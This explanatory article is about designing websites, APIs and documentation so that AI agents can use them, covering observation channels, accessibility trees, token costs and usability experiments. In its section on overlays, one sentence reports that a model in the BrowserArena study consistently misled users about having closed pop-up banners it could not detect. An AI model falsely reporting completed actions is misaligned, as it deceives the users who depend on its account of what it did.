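# Agent experience design: making websites, APIs and interfaces that AI agents can use

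## What agent experience means and how agents reach software

Agent experience (AX) is how well an AI agent working on someone's behalf can find, understand and operate software, and recover from errors in it. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly observes some software, chooses an action and carries it out, until it finishes the task or gives up. Agent experience design means shaping websites, programming interfaces and documentation to make this process work well. The term dates from 2025. Its main promoters are software companies, and they disagree about how much it covers. The word "experience" comes from "user experience", the established name for how a product works for the person using it, and doesn't imply that agents feel anything.

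### The agent loop

Suppose a person tells an agent to buy a refundable train ticket for under €80. The railway's website sells two fares: a fixed one at €59 with no refund and a flexible one at €74 that the buyer can cancel.

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, describe such an agent with a notation that they take from earlier work by Zhou and colleagues. The instruction is $i$. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and issues an action $a_t$ from a fixed set, which for a web agent includes clicking an element, typing text, opening an address and switching tabs. A policy $\pi$ chooses the action:

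$$\pi(a_t \mid i,\; o_t,\; a_{1:t-1},\; o_{1:t-1})$$

The expression gives the probability of each possible next action, given the instruction, the agent's current observation, and all its earlier actions and observations. The action moves the website from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a new observation, $o_{t+1}$.

For the train ticket, $o_1$ might be the railway's home page with its search form, and $a_1$ might be typing the departure station. A few steps later, the observation is a list of trains, each with two prices. The instruction rules out the €59 fare because it is non-refundable, but the agent may have to open a link marked "conditions" to learn this. The agent reads the conditions, goes back and selects the €74 fare. The formula includes the history because the agent still needs to remember those conditions on the payment page, where they are no longer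 visible.

The notation also separates the state from the observation. The state includes whatever the railway's servers hold, such as the seats left and the contents of the basket. The agent observes only what the interface exposes. If a click on "Buy" takes the money but the confirmation page fails to load, the state has changed, but the agent cannot tell from its observation.

The formula simplifies by including the policy's whole history, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Microsoft's *How to improve AI coding agent support for your SDK* (2026) explains that the harness, the software that feeds the model observations and runs its actions, controls what goes into that window and what drops out. An agent can therefore read the refund conditions but no longer have them in its context window when it pays.

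### Three routes to the same ticket

The most general route is through the web page. The agent controls a browser with automation software such as Playwright and receives the page as a screenshot, a structured text version of its elements (often the accessibility tree), or both. The railway need not do anything, and the agent can in principle attempt whatever a customer can. It must also handle features designed for customers to use by sight, including pop-ups, calendars and seat maps.

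An agent can take a shorter route through an API, a set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. It sends one request naming the stations, date and kind of fare, and gets back a structured list of matching tickets. The railway can also offer the same function as a tool, with a name, a description and a schema that states which inputs it accepts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering tools this way. Lù and colleagues point out that web APIs offer a far narrower range of actions than the websites they belong to, that they rarely let a caller manipulate a running state, such as the sort order of a shop's product list, and that their owners may refuse requests that come too often. If the railway's API lists fares but doesn't take payment, the agent has to return to the web page to buy the ticket. To handle such cases, Song and colleagues built a hybrid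 agent in 2025 that alternates between API calls and the browser within one task.

The third route is to write a program. For a single ticket this is roundabout, but a developer at a travel firm may ask a coding agent to build a booking feature on the railway's API. The loop stays the same. According to Microsoft, the harness sends the developer's instruction to the model along with information about the workspace and the available tools, the model replies with tool calls, and the exchange repeats until the model treats the job as done or needs more from the developer. What the agent observes now is documentation, source files and error messages, so the railway's documentation matters here as much as its booking page does on the first route. (Some sites publish a file called llms.txt to guide models through it.)

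A coding agent may never open that documentation, though. Microsoft (2026), in a follow-up article a week later, says the agent may read the docs, call the vendor's MCP server, or ignore both and guess from memory. If it guesses, a model that learned the railway's API from old pages will write calls that the railway has since deprecated, and a model that never saw the API will invent something plausible. If a competitor appears more often in the training data, the model may pick the competitor instead. Errors in code can also last longer, because faulty booking code can keep choosing the wrong fare for every customer until somebody notices, while an agent that picks the wrong fare on the booking page makes the mistake once, at the time of booking.

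### Affordances and signifiers

The concept of an "affordance" helps explain why an interface can work for a person but not for an agent. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term, and in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) he used it for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. An affordance depends on both the environment and the animal. For example, a ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler. For Gibson, an affordance exists whether or not the animal notices it. Software designers need a somewhat narrower definition, in which an affordance is an action that an environment makes possible for a particular actor, given what that actor can perceive and do.

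Don Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in the 1980s, and designers soon began to use it for visible cues, which was not what Gibson meant. Norman later proposed calling these cues "signifiers". For example, a door affords pushing, and the flat metal plate at hand height is a signifier that shows people that they should push, and where.

On the railway's page, the button for the €74 fare affords buying that fare. Its signifiers for a person are its colour, its raised edge and its place beside the price. An agent that receives only a text version of the page instead gets a role and a name, such as "button, Flexible, €74", provided that the developer supplied them. If the developer made the button out of a generic box and a script, a person still sees a button, but the agent may receive a line of plain text with no sign that it can be pressed, and so may not find out how to buy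 the fare. An agent that works from screenshots would find the button easily, but a screenshot leaves out whatever is inside a collapsed menu, as Lù and colleagues note, and the refund conditions could well be there.

The same paper illustrates this with two changes a site owner might make. If a company rewrites its site's code in a newer framework without changing the look, customers notice nothing, but an agent that reads the page's code receives completely different observations. A visual redesign that keeps the underlying architecture forces customers to relearn the page, though the code-reading agent may not have to. Site owners also create some differences deliberately, as when they install a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to let people through and keep programs out.

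### The term and its rivals

Mathias Biilmann, co-founder and chief executive of the web-hosting company Netlify, introduced the term "agent experience" in January 2025 in his blog essay *Introducing AX*. Netlify's *Agent Experience* page defines it as the "holistic experience AI agents will have as the user of a product". Biilmann warns software companies that they risk losing out to tools that work well with agents. If customers increasingly send agents to do their work, a product will lose those customers when agents cannot discover it, call it or recover from its errors.

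The name agent experience (AX) follows two older ones, user experience, which concerns the person who uses a product, and developer experience (DX), which concerns the programmer who builds on it. Netlify counts it as a failure of AX, not DX, when a customer's agent tries to integrate with an API and fails silently. Sean Roberts of Netlify, in *Agent Experience* (2025), places AX under user experience because an agent always acts for a person, and he distinguishes agents from other bots as "user-delegated" programs. Netlify's wording has since moved in the same direction. Its *Agent Experience moves upstream* (April 2026) describes AX as the practice of designing platforms, workflows and context so that agents can use software effectively for people. According to *Every website already has an agent experience and most are bad*, a No Hacks podcast episode with Biilmann, his retrospective one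 year after the first essay divided the subject into access, context, tools and orchestration.

Microsoft uses the term more narrowly. Its series for developers, which began in May 2026, defines AX as the practice of making AI coding agents work correctly with a company's technology. This includes the travel firm's developer but not the person who wants one train ticket. The narrower definition is practical because a company can check whether generated code runs and uses the right version of an API. Salesforce took a broader view in July 2025, asking for good usability "for and of agents", which also includes how well agents serve the people who deal with them. A chatbot that confuses customers is therefore an AX problem for Salesforce, but an ordinary user experience problem under Netlify's definition, because the agent is the product and not the user.

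Much of the advice on AX was good practice long before language models: clear labels, stable APIs, accurate documentation and error messages that explain the error. Accessibility specialists have asked for properly labelled buttons for decades. It is fair to ask whether this neglected work needed a new name, and the company that coined the name also sells a platform for agents to build on. But some of the advice deals with ways in which agents differ from every earlier user. Microsoft reports, from hundreds of agent sessions, that a tool can go unused because the harness dropped its description to save space, or because the developer asked to "set up authentication" and the tool's name was `configure-identity-provider`. A programmer might also be confused by the name but would look it up, while the dropped description has no real human counterpart.

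Enthusiasts overstate the case too. Netlify's page quotes Adam Silverman, co-founder of Agency AI, as saying that user interfaces are a thing of the past and that agents need only HTML, the code of web pages, to complete tasks with perfect accuracy. Lù and colleagues, who also want interfaces made for agents, consider the size of that code one of the main obstacles.

### How much traffic comes from agents

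Netlify describes agents as becoming "the primary users of software", and traffic statistics seem at first to support this. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites on Cloudflare is automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. Cloudflare's network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. In June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, put the automated share at 57.5% of requests for web content, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026).

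Bots' share of web traffic depends heavily on which requests are counted. The headline figure on Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the company's public statistics page, covers only requests for HTML pages. Bots made 34.8% of all web requests in June 2026 and 35.5% in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on the same Cloudflare data. The two measures probably differ because a person's browser also fetches each page's images, scripts and style sheets, while many bots fetch only the HTML.

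Automated traffic was already in the majority before 2026, and most of it does not come from agents. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold in 2026 when non-human traffic passed 50%. But people made only 43.5% of HTML requests in 2025, according to Cloudflare figures reproduced in PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. Automated systems with no connection to AI made 47.9%, Google's crawler 4.5%, and all other AI bots together about 4%. The balance also shifts from day to day. On 2 December 2025, people made 47% of HTML requests and non-AI bots 44%, according to Search Engine Journal.

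Most AI bots are crawlers, which collect pages in bulk and act for no user in particular. Cloudflare sorts the requests of verified AI crawlers by the purpose that each operator declares. Its category "user action" covers fetches that a person sets off, for instance by asking an assistant to read a page. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives these shares:

| Declared purpose | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
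|---|---|---|
| Training models | 40.82% | 47.62% |
| Mixed | 55.59% | 38.86% |
| Search | 1.32% | 8.26% |
| User action | 1.82% | 3.66% |
| Undeclared | 0.45% | 1.60% |

User action's share doubled in a year, and search grew sixfold. Cloudflare has relabelled this series twice since July 2026. Each change moved the training figures by several points, but the latest left user action unchanged. User-action requests appear to follow people's daily routines. In July 2025 Cloudflare traced nearly three quarters of them to ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages for OpenAI's chatbot, and found a clear daily cycle.

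The 3.66% figure both overcounts and undercounts agents. It includes an assistant that reads one timetable to answer a question and buys nothing. It probably misses an agent that drives an ordinary browser on its user's own computer, because the railway's server receives much the same requests from the agent as from the user. Request counts are also a poor measure of business, since a training crawler may fetch every page the railway has ever published, while the agent with €80 to spend needs perhaps a dozen.

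## How a page looks to an agent

An agent's observation channel is the form in which it receives the railway's page. Four channels are common on the web: a plain screenshot, the page's code, the accessibility tree, and a screenshot on which the harness has drawn numbers.

### One button in four channels

Beside the €74 fare is a button with the words "Buy refundable ticket". The developer could have written it in either of these ways:

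```html
<button type="submit">Buy refundable ticket</button>

<div class="fare-cta" onclick="buyFlexible()">Buy refundable ticket</div>
```

The first line uses HTML's own button element. The second uses a `div`, HTML's generic box, with a style sheet and a script to make it pass for a button. The two versions reach an agent as follows:

| Channel | Real button | Styled div |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A coloured rectangle with the words | The same rectangle |
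| Page code (DOM) | A `button` element | A `div` element, perhaps with a telling attribute |
| Accessibility tree | `button "Buy refundable ticket" [ref=e12]` | `text: Buy refundable ticket` |
| Marked screenshot | The rectangle, numbered 12 | The rectangle, with a number only if the harness recognises it as clickable |

A screenshot looks the same either way. *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's advice to site owners by Kulikowski and More, notes that a screenshot may show where a button is but not what pressing it does.

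The DOM (Document Object Model) is the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code. An agent that reads it can infer from the `onclick` attribute that the div responds to clicks. But developers often attach that behaviour from a separate script, which leaves the agent only the class name, `fare-cta`, as a clue.

The accessibility tree is the browser's reduced version of the DOM, made for screen readers and other assistive technology. The div may appear in this tree only as text, which an agent could mistake for a heading. According to *Region4Web* (2026), BrowserGym, a harness that many researchers use, deletes every generic element that has no properties of its own, which also removes the boxes that group related content. The €74 price and its button may sit together in one box on the page, but in the flattened text they are two lines in a long list of fares and buttons.

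A harness can fix some of this. The one in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) adds a "clickable" marker to elements that respond to clicks. Marked screenshots depend on the same kind of detection, since the harness has to identify which elements to number.

### How the browser computes roles, names and states

The browser builds the tree by creating an object for each DOM element that it exposes to assistive technology. Each object has a role, such as button or link, and may have a name and states. The role usually comes from the HTML element, but developers can override it with a `role` attribute. States also come from attributes. For example, `disabled` marks a button as unavailable, and `aria-expanded="false"` marks a menu as closed. W3C's *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.1* standardises how browsers expose this information to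 accessibility APIs.

Names take more work. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft from the web's main standards body, lays down the procedure. A hidden element normally gets an empty name. For other elements, leaving aside some rules for controls nested inside labels, the browser takes the first of these sources that yields any text:

1. other elements that an `aria-labelledby` attribute points to;
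2. the element's `aria-label` attribute;
3. a label native to HTML, such as a form field's `<label>` or an image's `alt` text;
4. the element's own contents, if its role allows this;
5. its tooltip text, from the `title` attribute.

None of items 1 to 3 applies to the real button, so its name comes from its contents. If a developer later adds `aria-label="Continue"`, the attribute overrides the visible text. An agent that reads the accessibility tree then finds a button named "Continue", while the screenshot still shows "Buy refundable ticket".

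The div does worse because its role is "generic", and the New Zealand Government's *Accessible names* explains that page authors may not name elements with that role. Suppose the developer replaces the words with a ticket icon and puts "Buy refundable ticket" in an `aria-label` on the div. Under the W3C draft, the computed name is still empty, so the tree lacks both the role and the words.

The browser leaves an element out of the accessibility tree if it is hidden with the CSS settings `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`, or with `aria-hidden="true"`. It keeps elements that a customer can't see because they are fully transparent, off screen or behind something else.

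Each harness then applies its own filter. The one with the "clickable" marker drops elements that are off screen or covered, while Anthropic's *Browser use tool* returns only visible elements by default and adds those outside the visible area on request. Two agents that both read "the accessibility tree" of the railway's page may therefore receive quite different text. Even a complete tree omits some information. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints an old Wikipedia page in three channels, and the tree keeps each link's text but not its address.

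### From an intention to a click

After the agent decides to buy the flexible fare, it has to specify the right button in a form the harness can act on, a step called grounding.

In the tree, grounding means copying a reference. Playwright's *Snapshots* documents a format that gives elements short codes such as `e12`. The agent calls `browser_click` with the code, and Playwright clicks that element wherever it is on the screen. Agents that read page code or marked screenshots use numbers in much the same way. If the div has neither a code nor a number, the agent cannot click it this way, even if it has worked out from the text that the div must be the button.

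An agent that works from a plain screenshot has to give coordinates. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* counts them in pixels from the top left of the image the model received, which is often smaller than the real screen. If the harness shrinks a 2,880 × 1,800 display to 1,440 × 900 and the model picks (1,020, 610), the harness must click at (2,040, 1,220). Without this conversion, the click lands in the wrong place. Shrinking also makes small print harder to read, so Anthropic provides a zoom action that returns part of the screen at full resolution. OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends sending screenshots at their original size, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this makes clicks more accurate.

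Coordinates fail when the layout moves. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested an agent on a page where a banner appeared after two seconds and pushed the target button aside. Clicks aimed at the button's original position missed in all 100 trials. When the software took a newer screenshot and corrected the position just before clicking, all 100 hit. References survive such shifts, but they expire when the page navigates or its DOM changes substantially. Anthropic tells developers to return a stale-reference error so that the model reads the page again.

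### What each channel misses

Screenshots leave out whatever is below the visible part of the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from images may have to scroll before it can choose a button that a text-based agent already has in its list. Collapsed content is missing from screenshots and can be missing from text too. If the refund conditions are in a closed panel, the page code probably contains them in full. The accessibility tree doesn't contain them if the site closes the panel with `display:none`, which removes content from the tree, as W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* illustrates. If the site fetches the conditions from its server only when somebody opens the panel, no channel contains them until then.

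Hover text behaves similarly. Suppose the flexible fare's €5 cancellation fee appears only when a customer rests the pointer on a small "i". A screenshot won't show the fee until the agent moves the pointer there, which it has little reason to do. If the developer put the text in a `title` attribute, the browser can use it as the element's name or description, but a harness that prints only names may drop the description. A tooltip that a script creates on hover doesn't exist until the pointer arrives.

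Some information appears and disappears while the agent is thinking. Chen and Wang asked an agent to click a notification that stayed on the screen for four seconds. When the screen was paused until the agent responded, the agent succeeded every time. On a live screen, it identified the right target but failed every time because it took 5.3 seconds to respond. A railway message such as "Only 1 seat left at this price" could also appear and disappear between two screenshots. Reading the tree wouldn't help if the site had deleted the message before the next reading.

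The opposite problem is content that arrives late. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 61 of 335 failures to tools that reported success or passed on the state of the interface before it had finished updating. An agent that captures the railway's results page half a second too early may get an empty list and conclude that there are no trains. Anthropic's browser tool lets the model pause for up to 30 seconds. Developers can also give the model a log of the page's network requests, which may show that a failed request is the reason a page never finishes loading.

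Overlays cause trouble whether an agent reads a page as text or as an image. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a flight-booking page with a privacy notice on top. The agent with the tree missed that the notice blocked the page and tried to use the controls behind it, which browsers keep in the tree even when they are covered. The agent with the screenshot recognised the notice but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, consistently misled users about having closed pop-up banners that it had no means of identifying. Users still ranked it first of five models across 109 comparisons.

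Screenshots are most clearly useful when a page shows state only through colour. If free seats are green and taken ones grey, a screenshot shows the difference, while the tree may list only `button "12A"` and `button "12B"`. The page code might include a class name such as `seat-taken`. If the railway draws its seat map on a canvas, a blank area that a script paints pixel by pixel, individual seats often have no useful elements. Anthropic's tool falls back on screenshots and coordinates for such content.

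### What it costs to read a page

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. If an agent reads $T$ tokens at each of $n$ steps and the provider charges $p$ dollars per million input tokens, the cost of reading is

$$C = \frac{n \times T \times p}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Lù and colleagues give the extreme example of a page whose DOM is a million tokens long. They assume a price of $2 per million tokens for an agent based on GPT-4.1, so reading the page at each of 20 steps costs $40, about half the price of a train ticket.

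Most pages are smaller, and harnesses rarely send all of the code. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, measured average input per step on ServiceNow, a platform for office work. The table applies Lù and colleagues' price and number of steps to those measurements:

| What the agent receives | Tokens per step | Cost of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw DOM (Lù and colleagues' example) | 1,000,000 | $40.00 |
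| HTML | 56,653 | $2.27 |
| Accessibility tree and screenshot | 7,446 | $0.30 |
| Accessibility tree | 6,720 | $0.27 |

The bill rises in proportion to the model's price. At $5 per million tokens, the tree would cost 67 cents and the HTML $5.67.

The screenshot added only 726 tokens per step in these measurements, which seems at odds with Kulikowski and More's warning that images are expensive. Anthropic also writes that reading the tree of a typical page often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. The disagreement may come from differences in resolution and in how each provider converts images into tokens. A full-size image of the kind OpenAI recommends uses many more tokens than a small one.

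Tool definitions and the agent's memory can use more tokens than the page itself. Anthropic's browser tool adds about 6,600 tokens of definitions to each request, nearly as many as the tree. If the agent's memory resends every earlier page along with the current one, the agent reads 210 pages over 20 steps instead of 20. With the 6,720-token tree, that raises the cost from 27 cents to $2.82, before any discount for repeated text. Enomoto and colleagues gave agents up to nine earlier pages and found that sending only what had changed since the previous step cut the average input from 39,011 to 13,670 tokens per step. GPT-5.1, at its high reasoning setting, completed 58.8% of the tasks either way.

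Further pruning is possible. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a method that compresses the DOM to roughly 1,000 tokens, which would reduce the cost of the 20 steps to about four cents. The survey notes that the method's running time and the running costs of several others are unreported, so the saving is uncertain. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) tested rule-based pruning of the accessibility tree on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. Pruning had a small and mixed effect on success, but it saved most of the tokens needed for five more steps, and those steps improved the results.

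### Which channels agents use and how they compare

Tool makers' documentation describes different ways of showing a page to an agent. Anthropic's computer use tool uses only screenshots and coordinates. Its browser tool, in a version dated August 2026, gives Claude both the tree and screenshots, and Anthropic advises reading the tree first. OpenAI's built-in tool works from screenshots, but developers can instead let the model write short scripts that inspect the DOM. In Google's *Computer use* guide for Gemini, the developer's software takes screenshots and uses coordinates to click. Playwright's server for agents sends accessibility snapshots instead of screenshots.

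The open-source tool browser-use, which Anupam and colleagues used in their tests, combines a numbered list of page elements with a screenshot labelled with the same numbers. Search Engine Journal's *How AI Agents See Your Website (And How To Build For Them)* quotes the makers of two consumer browsers. OpenAI says its ChatGPT Atlas browser interprets pages with the help of ARIA tags, the family of attributes that includes `aria-label`, and Perplexity describes a mixture of tree snapshots and "selective vision" for its browser, Comet. The article concludes that the industry is converging on the accessibility tree, which seems too strong given how many of these tools use screenshots. The tree is even less dependable outside the browser. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents across desktop, mobile and web software, uses screenshots by default because not every application supplies clean structural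 data.

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, made the most direct comparison. They built 2,910 short tasks around ordinary web controls, such as date pickers and filter menus, and ran the same models on them with the same harness, changing only what the agent received and how it pointed. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | Tree and screenshot | Marked screenshot | Screenshot only |
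|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 mini scored 34 percentage points lower with screenshots alone than with the tree, while GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher. Numbered marks did worse than the tree for every model, and worse than a plain screenshot for both versions of GPT-5.4. Guan and colleagues suggest that the numbers clutter the image for models that can already navigate it.

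Clutter also affected which method worked better. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 completed 86.1% of tasks from screenshots and 81.6% with the tree. On moderately cluttered pages, it completed 72.6% from screenshots and 82.3% with the tree. A railway's results page, with its repeated fares and promotional boxes, probably belongs in the cluttered group. The type of control can also change which method works better. Browser-use had the highest overall score with every model that ran it, helped by being allowed several actions per step, but it averaged only 29.7% on drag-and-drop tasks, against 57.4% for plain screenshots.

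Enomoto and colleagues compared the tree with the page's fuller HTML on 330 ServiceNow tasks. GPT-5.1's success rate at its high reasoning setting rose from 55.8% with the tree to 73.3% with HTML, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 52.4% to 67.0%. The smaller open model gpt-oss-20b, also at its high setting, fell from 46.4% to 27.6% and more often tried to use elements that didn't exist. The HTML included layout information, such as which element lies on top of another, and agents that received it had fewer clicks intercepted by overlapping elements. The researchers suspect that this explains part of the gain, but they didn't test it by removing the layout information.

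These results come from one platform, and newer models may handle long pages better than the ones tested. The gains came mostly from filtering and sorting lists and reading charts. On ordering from a catalogue, the task most like buying a train ticket, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with HTML and GPT-5.1 did barely better, with more than eight times as many tokens.

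## Changing a shared page so that agents can use it

A railway can build its booking page so that agents can recognise the refundable fare in every observation channel, since it cannot choose which one an agent will use. Most advice on how to do this assumes that people and agents share one page. The advice comes from browser makers, accessibility specialists and a few experiments, and the experiments support only some of it.

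### Rules for a shared page

The railway could write its choice of fares like this:

```html
<fieldset>
  <legend>Choose a fare</legend>
  <label><input type="radio" name="fare" value="fixed">
    Fixed, €59, no refund</label>
  <label><input type="radio" name="fare" value="flexible">
    Flexible, €74, refundable for a €5 fee</label>
</fieldset>
<p role="status">Flexible fare selected. Total: €74.</p>
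<a href="/trains">Back to the list of trains</a>
<button type="submit">Continue to payment</button>
```

The controls are all native HTML elements, so the browser supplies their roles and states, including which fare the visitor has selected, and makes them work with a keyboard. A developer who builds the same controls from styled boxes has to add all of this by hand.

The controls have the same names as their visible text, so an agent that reads the accessibility tree, an agent that works from screenshots and a customer watching either of them can all refer to the same label. Each fare's label also includes the price and refund terms, so they stay with the right fare even if a harness flattens the page into a list of lines.

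The page shows both fares and the €5 fee from the start, though many sites would put the fee in a tooltip. The status line also stays in place. A common alternative is a "toast", a small message that appears in a corner and fades after a few seconds. An agent that misses the toast may conclude that its click failed and click again.

The railway should also reserve space for banners that load late, so that they don't push buttons aside. Buttons should stay in the same place from page to page too, unlike in Kulikowski and More's example of a shop that puts "Add to cart" in a different place for each category of product. The link back to the list gives the agent a visible way to go back after a wrong choice. A customer might swipe or press Escape, but nothing on the page shows an agent that these would work.

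Kulikowski and More's checklist on web.dev, Google's site for web developers, covers much of the same ground:

- Use `<button>` and `<a>` for things that visitors press. Where that is impossible, give the element a role and a `tabindex`, the attribute that lets the keyboard reach it.
- Link every form field to its `<label>` with the `for` attribute.
- Don't put transparent layers over controls, because an agent's visual analysis may discard whatever is underneath.
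- Make every necessary control visible and larger than 8 square pixels, or the analysis may filter it out.
- Set the style `cursor: pointer` on anything that responds to a click.
- Keep the layout stable.
- Declare WebMCP tools, which are functions that a page offers to agents directly.

The size limit is so low that almost any button a person can hit will pass, even if Google means 8 pixels on each side rather than 8 square pixels, which is less than a 3 × 3 square. The checklist comes without measurements, so a developer can't tell which items matter most. It also leaves out lasting confirmation messages and ways to go back.

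Google has since built some of this advice into Lighthouse, its tool for auditing web pages. *Lighthouse agentic browsing* (Zeunert, 2026) reports that version 13.3 added a category of checks in May 2026, covering the accessibility tree, content that moves after loading, WebMCP and llms.txt. Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring* also describes a check for controls that work but are missing from the accessibility tree. Lighthouse inspects the page without having an agent try to buy anything, so a railway's site could pass every check and still hide its refund terms.

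### Affora and the component libraries

Gao (2026), an independent researcher, tested several of these rules in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*. Gao built Affora, a design system (a set of reusable interface components with rules for combining them). The agents ran mainly on Luna and Terra, two variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, at a low reasoning setting.

The first study compared versions of sixty interactive components, such as dialogs, menus and date pickers. Gao built each one in plain HTML and again with eight libraries of ready-made components, keeping the tasks and their content the same.

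| Implementation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Plain HTML | 91% |
| Tailwind | 87% |
| Bootstrap | 86% |
| Chakra | 84% |
| Ant Design | 82% |
| Mantine | 77% |
| React Aria | 76% |
| shadcn | 70% |
| MUI | 68% |

Some components were hard in every version. Across all nine implementations, agents succeeded in 23 of 27 attempts with date pickers, 10 of 27 with toasts and 3 of 27 with sliders. Even the native HTML slider worked in only one of three attempts, so using native elements doesn't guarantee that agents will succeed.

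Gao attributes the failures to choices that appear only after the agent does something, controls whose role or state is hard to determine, and outcomes that barely show in the page's structure. In a repair experiment, correcting roles, names and other semantics raised the success rate from 43% to 67%. Keeping choices and state on the page as well raised it to 90%. The second repair added about as much as the first, although advice to web developers usually concentrates on semantics.

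Appearance mattered far less. The second study tested five components in sixteen visual themes and six layouts. Agents that read the DOM completed 99.5% of tasks, the same as with the browser's default look. Agents that worked from images completed 92%, compared with 94% for the default look. Gao then varied single visual cues in five steps, from styling that contradicts convention to styling that reinforces it. Success stayed between 98.7% and 99.8%, with no trend. The agent in this test received marked screenshots, so it hardly needed the cues. An agent working from plain screenshots could do worse with a button that doesn't look like one. Even so, the railway can probably keep its colours and typefaces.

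The third study tested seven established principles of interaction design on agents. Error messages that named the remedy helped agents recover. An example would be "Enter a return date after 14 May" instead of "Invalid date". Splitting a form into several steps added actions and didn't raise completion. Explaining why a button was disabled didn't consistently help. Confirmation steps also added actions, though the study didn't measure their value as a safeguard. Gao's index of Affora's twenty principles lists eleven as measured at least in part, three as having shown no effect under at least some conditions, and the other six as observed or only proposed.

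### Where Affora helped and where it did not

Gao next compared Affora with other ways of helping an agent, using interfaces created for the comparison that covered five subject areas. One alternative added ARIA attributes and structured data to the existing page. Another left the page unchanged and gave the agent a file of written instructions.

| Version | Primary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
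| Original page | 46/60 | 28/33 |
| ARIA and structured data added | 45/60 | 29/33 |
| Instruction file | 60/60 | 32/33 |
| Affora | 60/60 | 33/33 |

The instruction file did as well as the redesign on the primary tasks. It also takes less work to write, though somebody has to update it whenever the page changes. Agents using a fifth version, which had WebMCP-style functions, succeeded in all 55 attempts, but on a different set of tasks.

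Because the same person wrote the rules and the pages, 60 out of 60 says little about other people's websites. Gao therefore also tried Affora on interfaces that others had built:

| Interface | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| shadcn-admin, target behind an unhelpful label | 16/71 | 46/72 |
| shadcn-admin, target behind a predictable label | 70/89 | 66/89 |
| shadcn-admin, target already visible | 82/88 | 81/90 |
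| Ant Design Pro, target behind an unhelpful label | 12/18 | 18/18 |
| Ant Design Pro, target behind a predictable label | 0/79 | 11/78 |
| Ant Design Pro, target already visible | 86/86 | 89/89 |
| MUI dashboard template | 95/120 | 97/120 |
| Atomic CRM | 71/98 | 70/99 |
| Magento shop, components already sound | 7/40 | 7/40 |
| WebShop, published rules | 9/117 | 9/117 |
| WebShop, after adding a rule | 9/117 | 80/117 |

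Affora's redesign helped most where the agent needed something that a label didn't hint at, and it changed almost nothing where controls were already visible or well built. If the railway keeps its refund terms in a closed panel called "More information", opening the panel by default could help a good deal. Agents may well find the terms anyway if the panel is called "Refund conditions".

A further test on the Magento shop supports this reading. When Gao introduced a fault into the shop's components, successes fell from 33 to 16 out of 216, and repairing the fault brought them back to 34. Even after the repair, the agents failed more than four tasks in five, for reasons unrelated to the fault.

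WebShop is an imitation online shop that researchers use to test agents. Its pages use hidden radio buttons, a common technique in which the developer hides the browser's own control and shows a styled label in its place. Affora's published rules didn't cover this technique, and success stayed at 9 out of 117. With a new rule for it, success rose to 80. Gao treats this as a diagnosis, not as proof that the rules generalise, because the new rule was written after the failure and tested on the same shop. Other sites will have faults that nobody has written a rule for yet.

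Another test measured how many actions and tokens agents used in a workflow for publishing a software release. With Affora, they needed 21–40% fewer actions and 24–41% fewer tokens, but each comparison is based on only one or two pairs of successful runs.

Gao acknowledges that the models were small or mid-tier, that the outside interfaces were mostly shops and administrative tools, and that no people took part. Stronger models might get past faults that stopped these. The claim that the pages stay familiar to human visitors is therefore based only on the design.

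### Nielsen's heuristics, revised for agents

Designers have long reviewed interfaces against ten usability heuristics that Jakob Nielsen drew up in the 1990s. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, judged that five of them apply directly to agents: consistency, efficiency of use, recognition rather than recall, error prevention, and help in diagnosing and recovering from errors. Recognition matters because an agent's context window is limited, and a cue on the screen is easier to use than one it has to recover from earlier steps.

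The other five can mislead if a designer applies them with only people in mind:

- Visible system status fails when the sign is brief, because an agent sees separate screenshots and not a continuous picture.
- Minimalist design can leave bare icons that an agent confuses with each other.
- Matching the real world can mean that a reader turns pages by swiping, as in a paper book, which an agent may never work out.
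- User control often depends on hidden shortcuts, and a choice of several routes can confuse an agent.
- Help pages take extra steps to find and read, and each step is another chance to go wrong.

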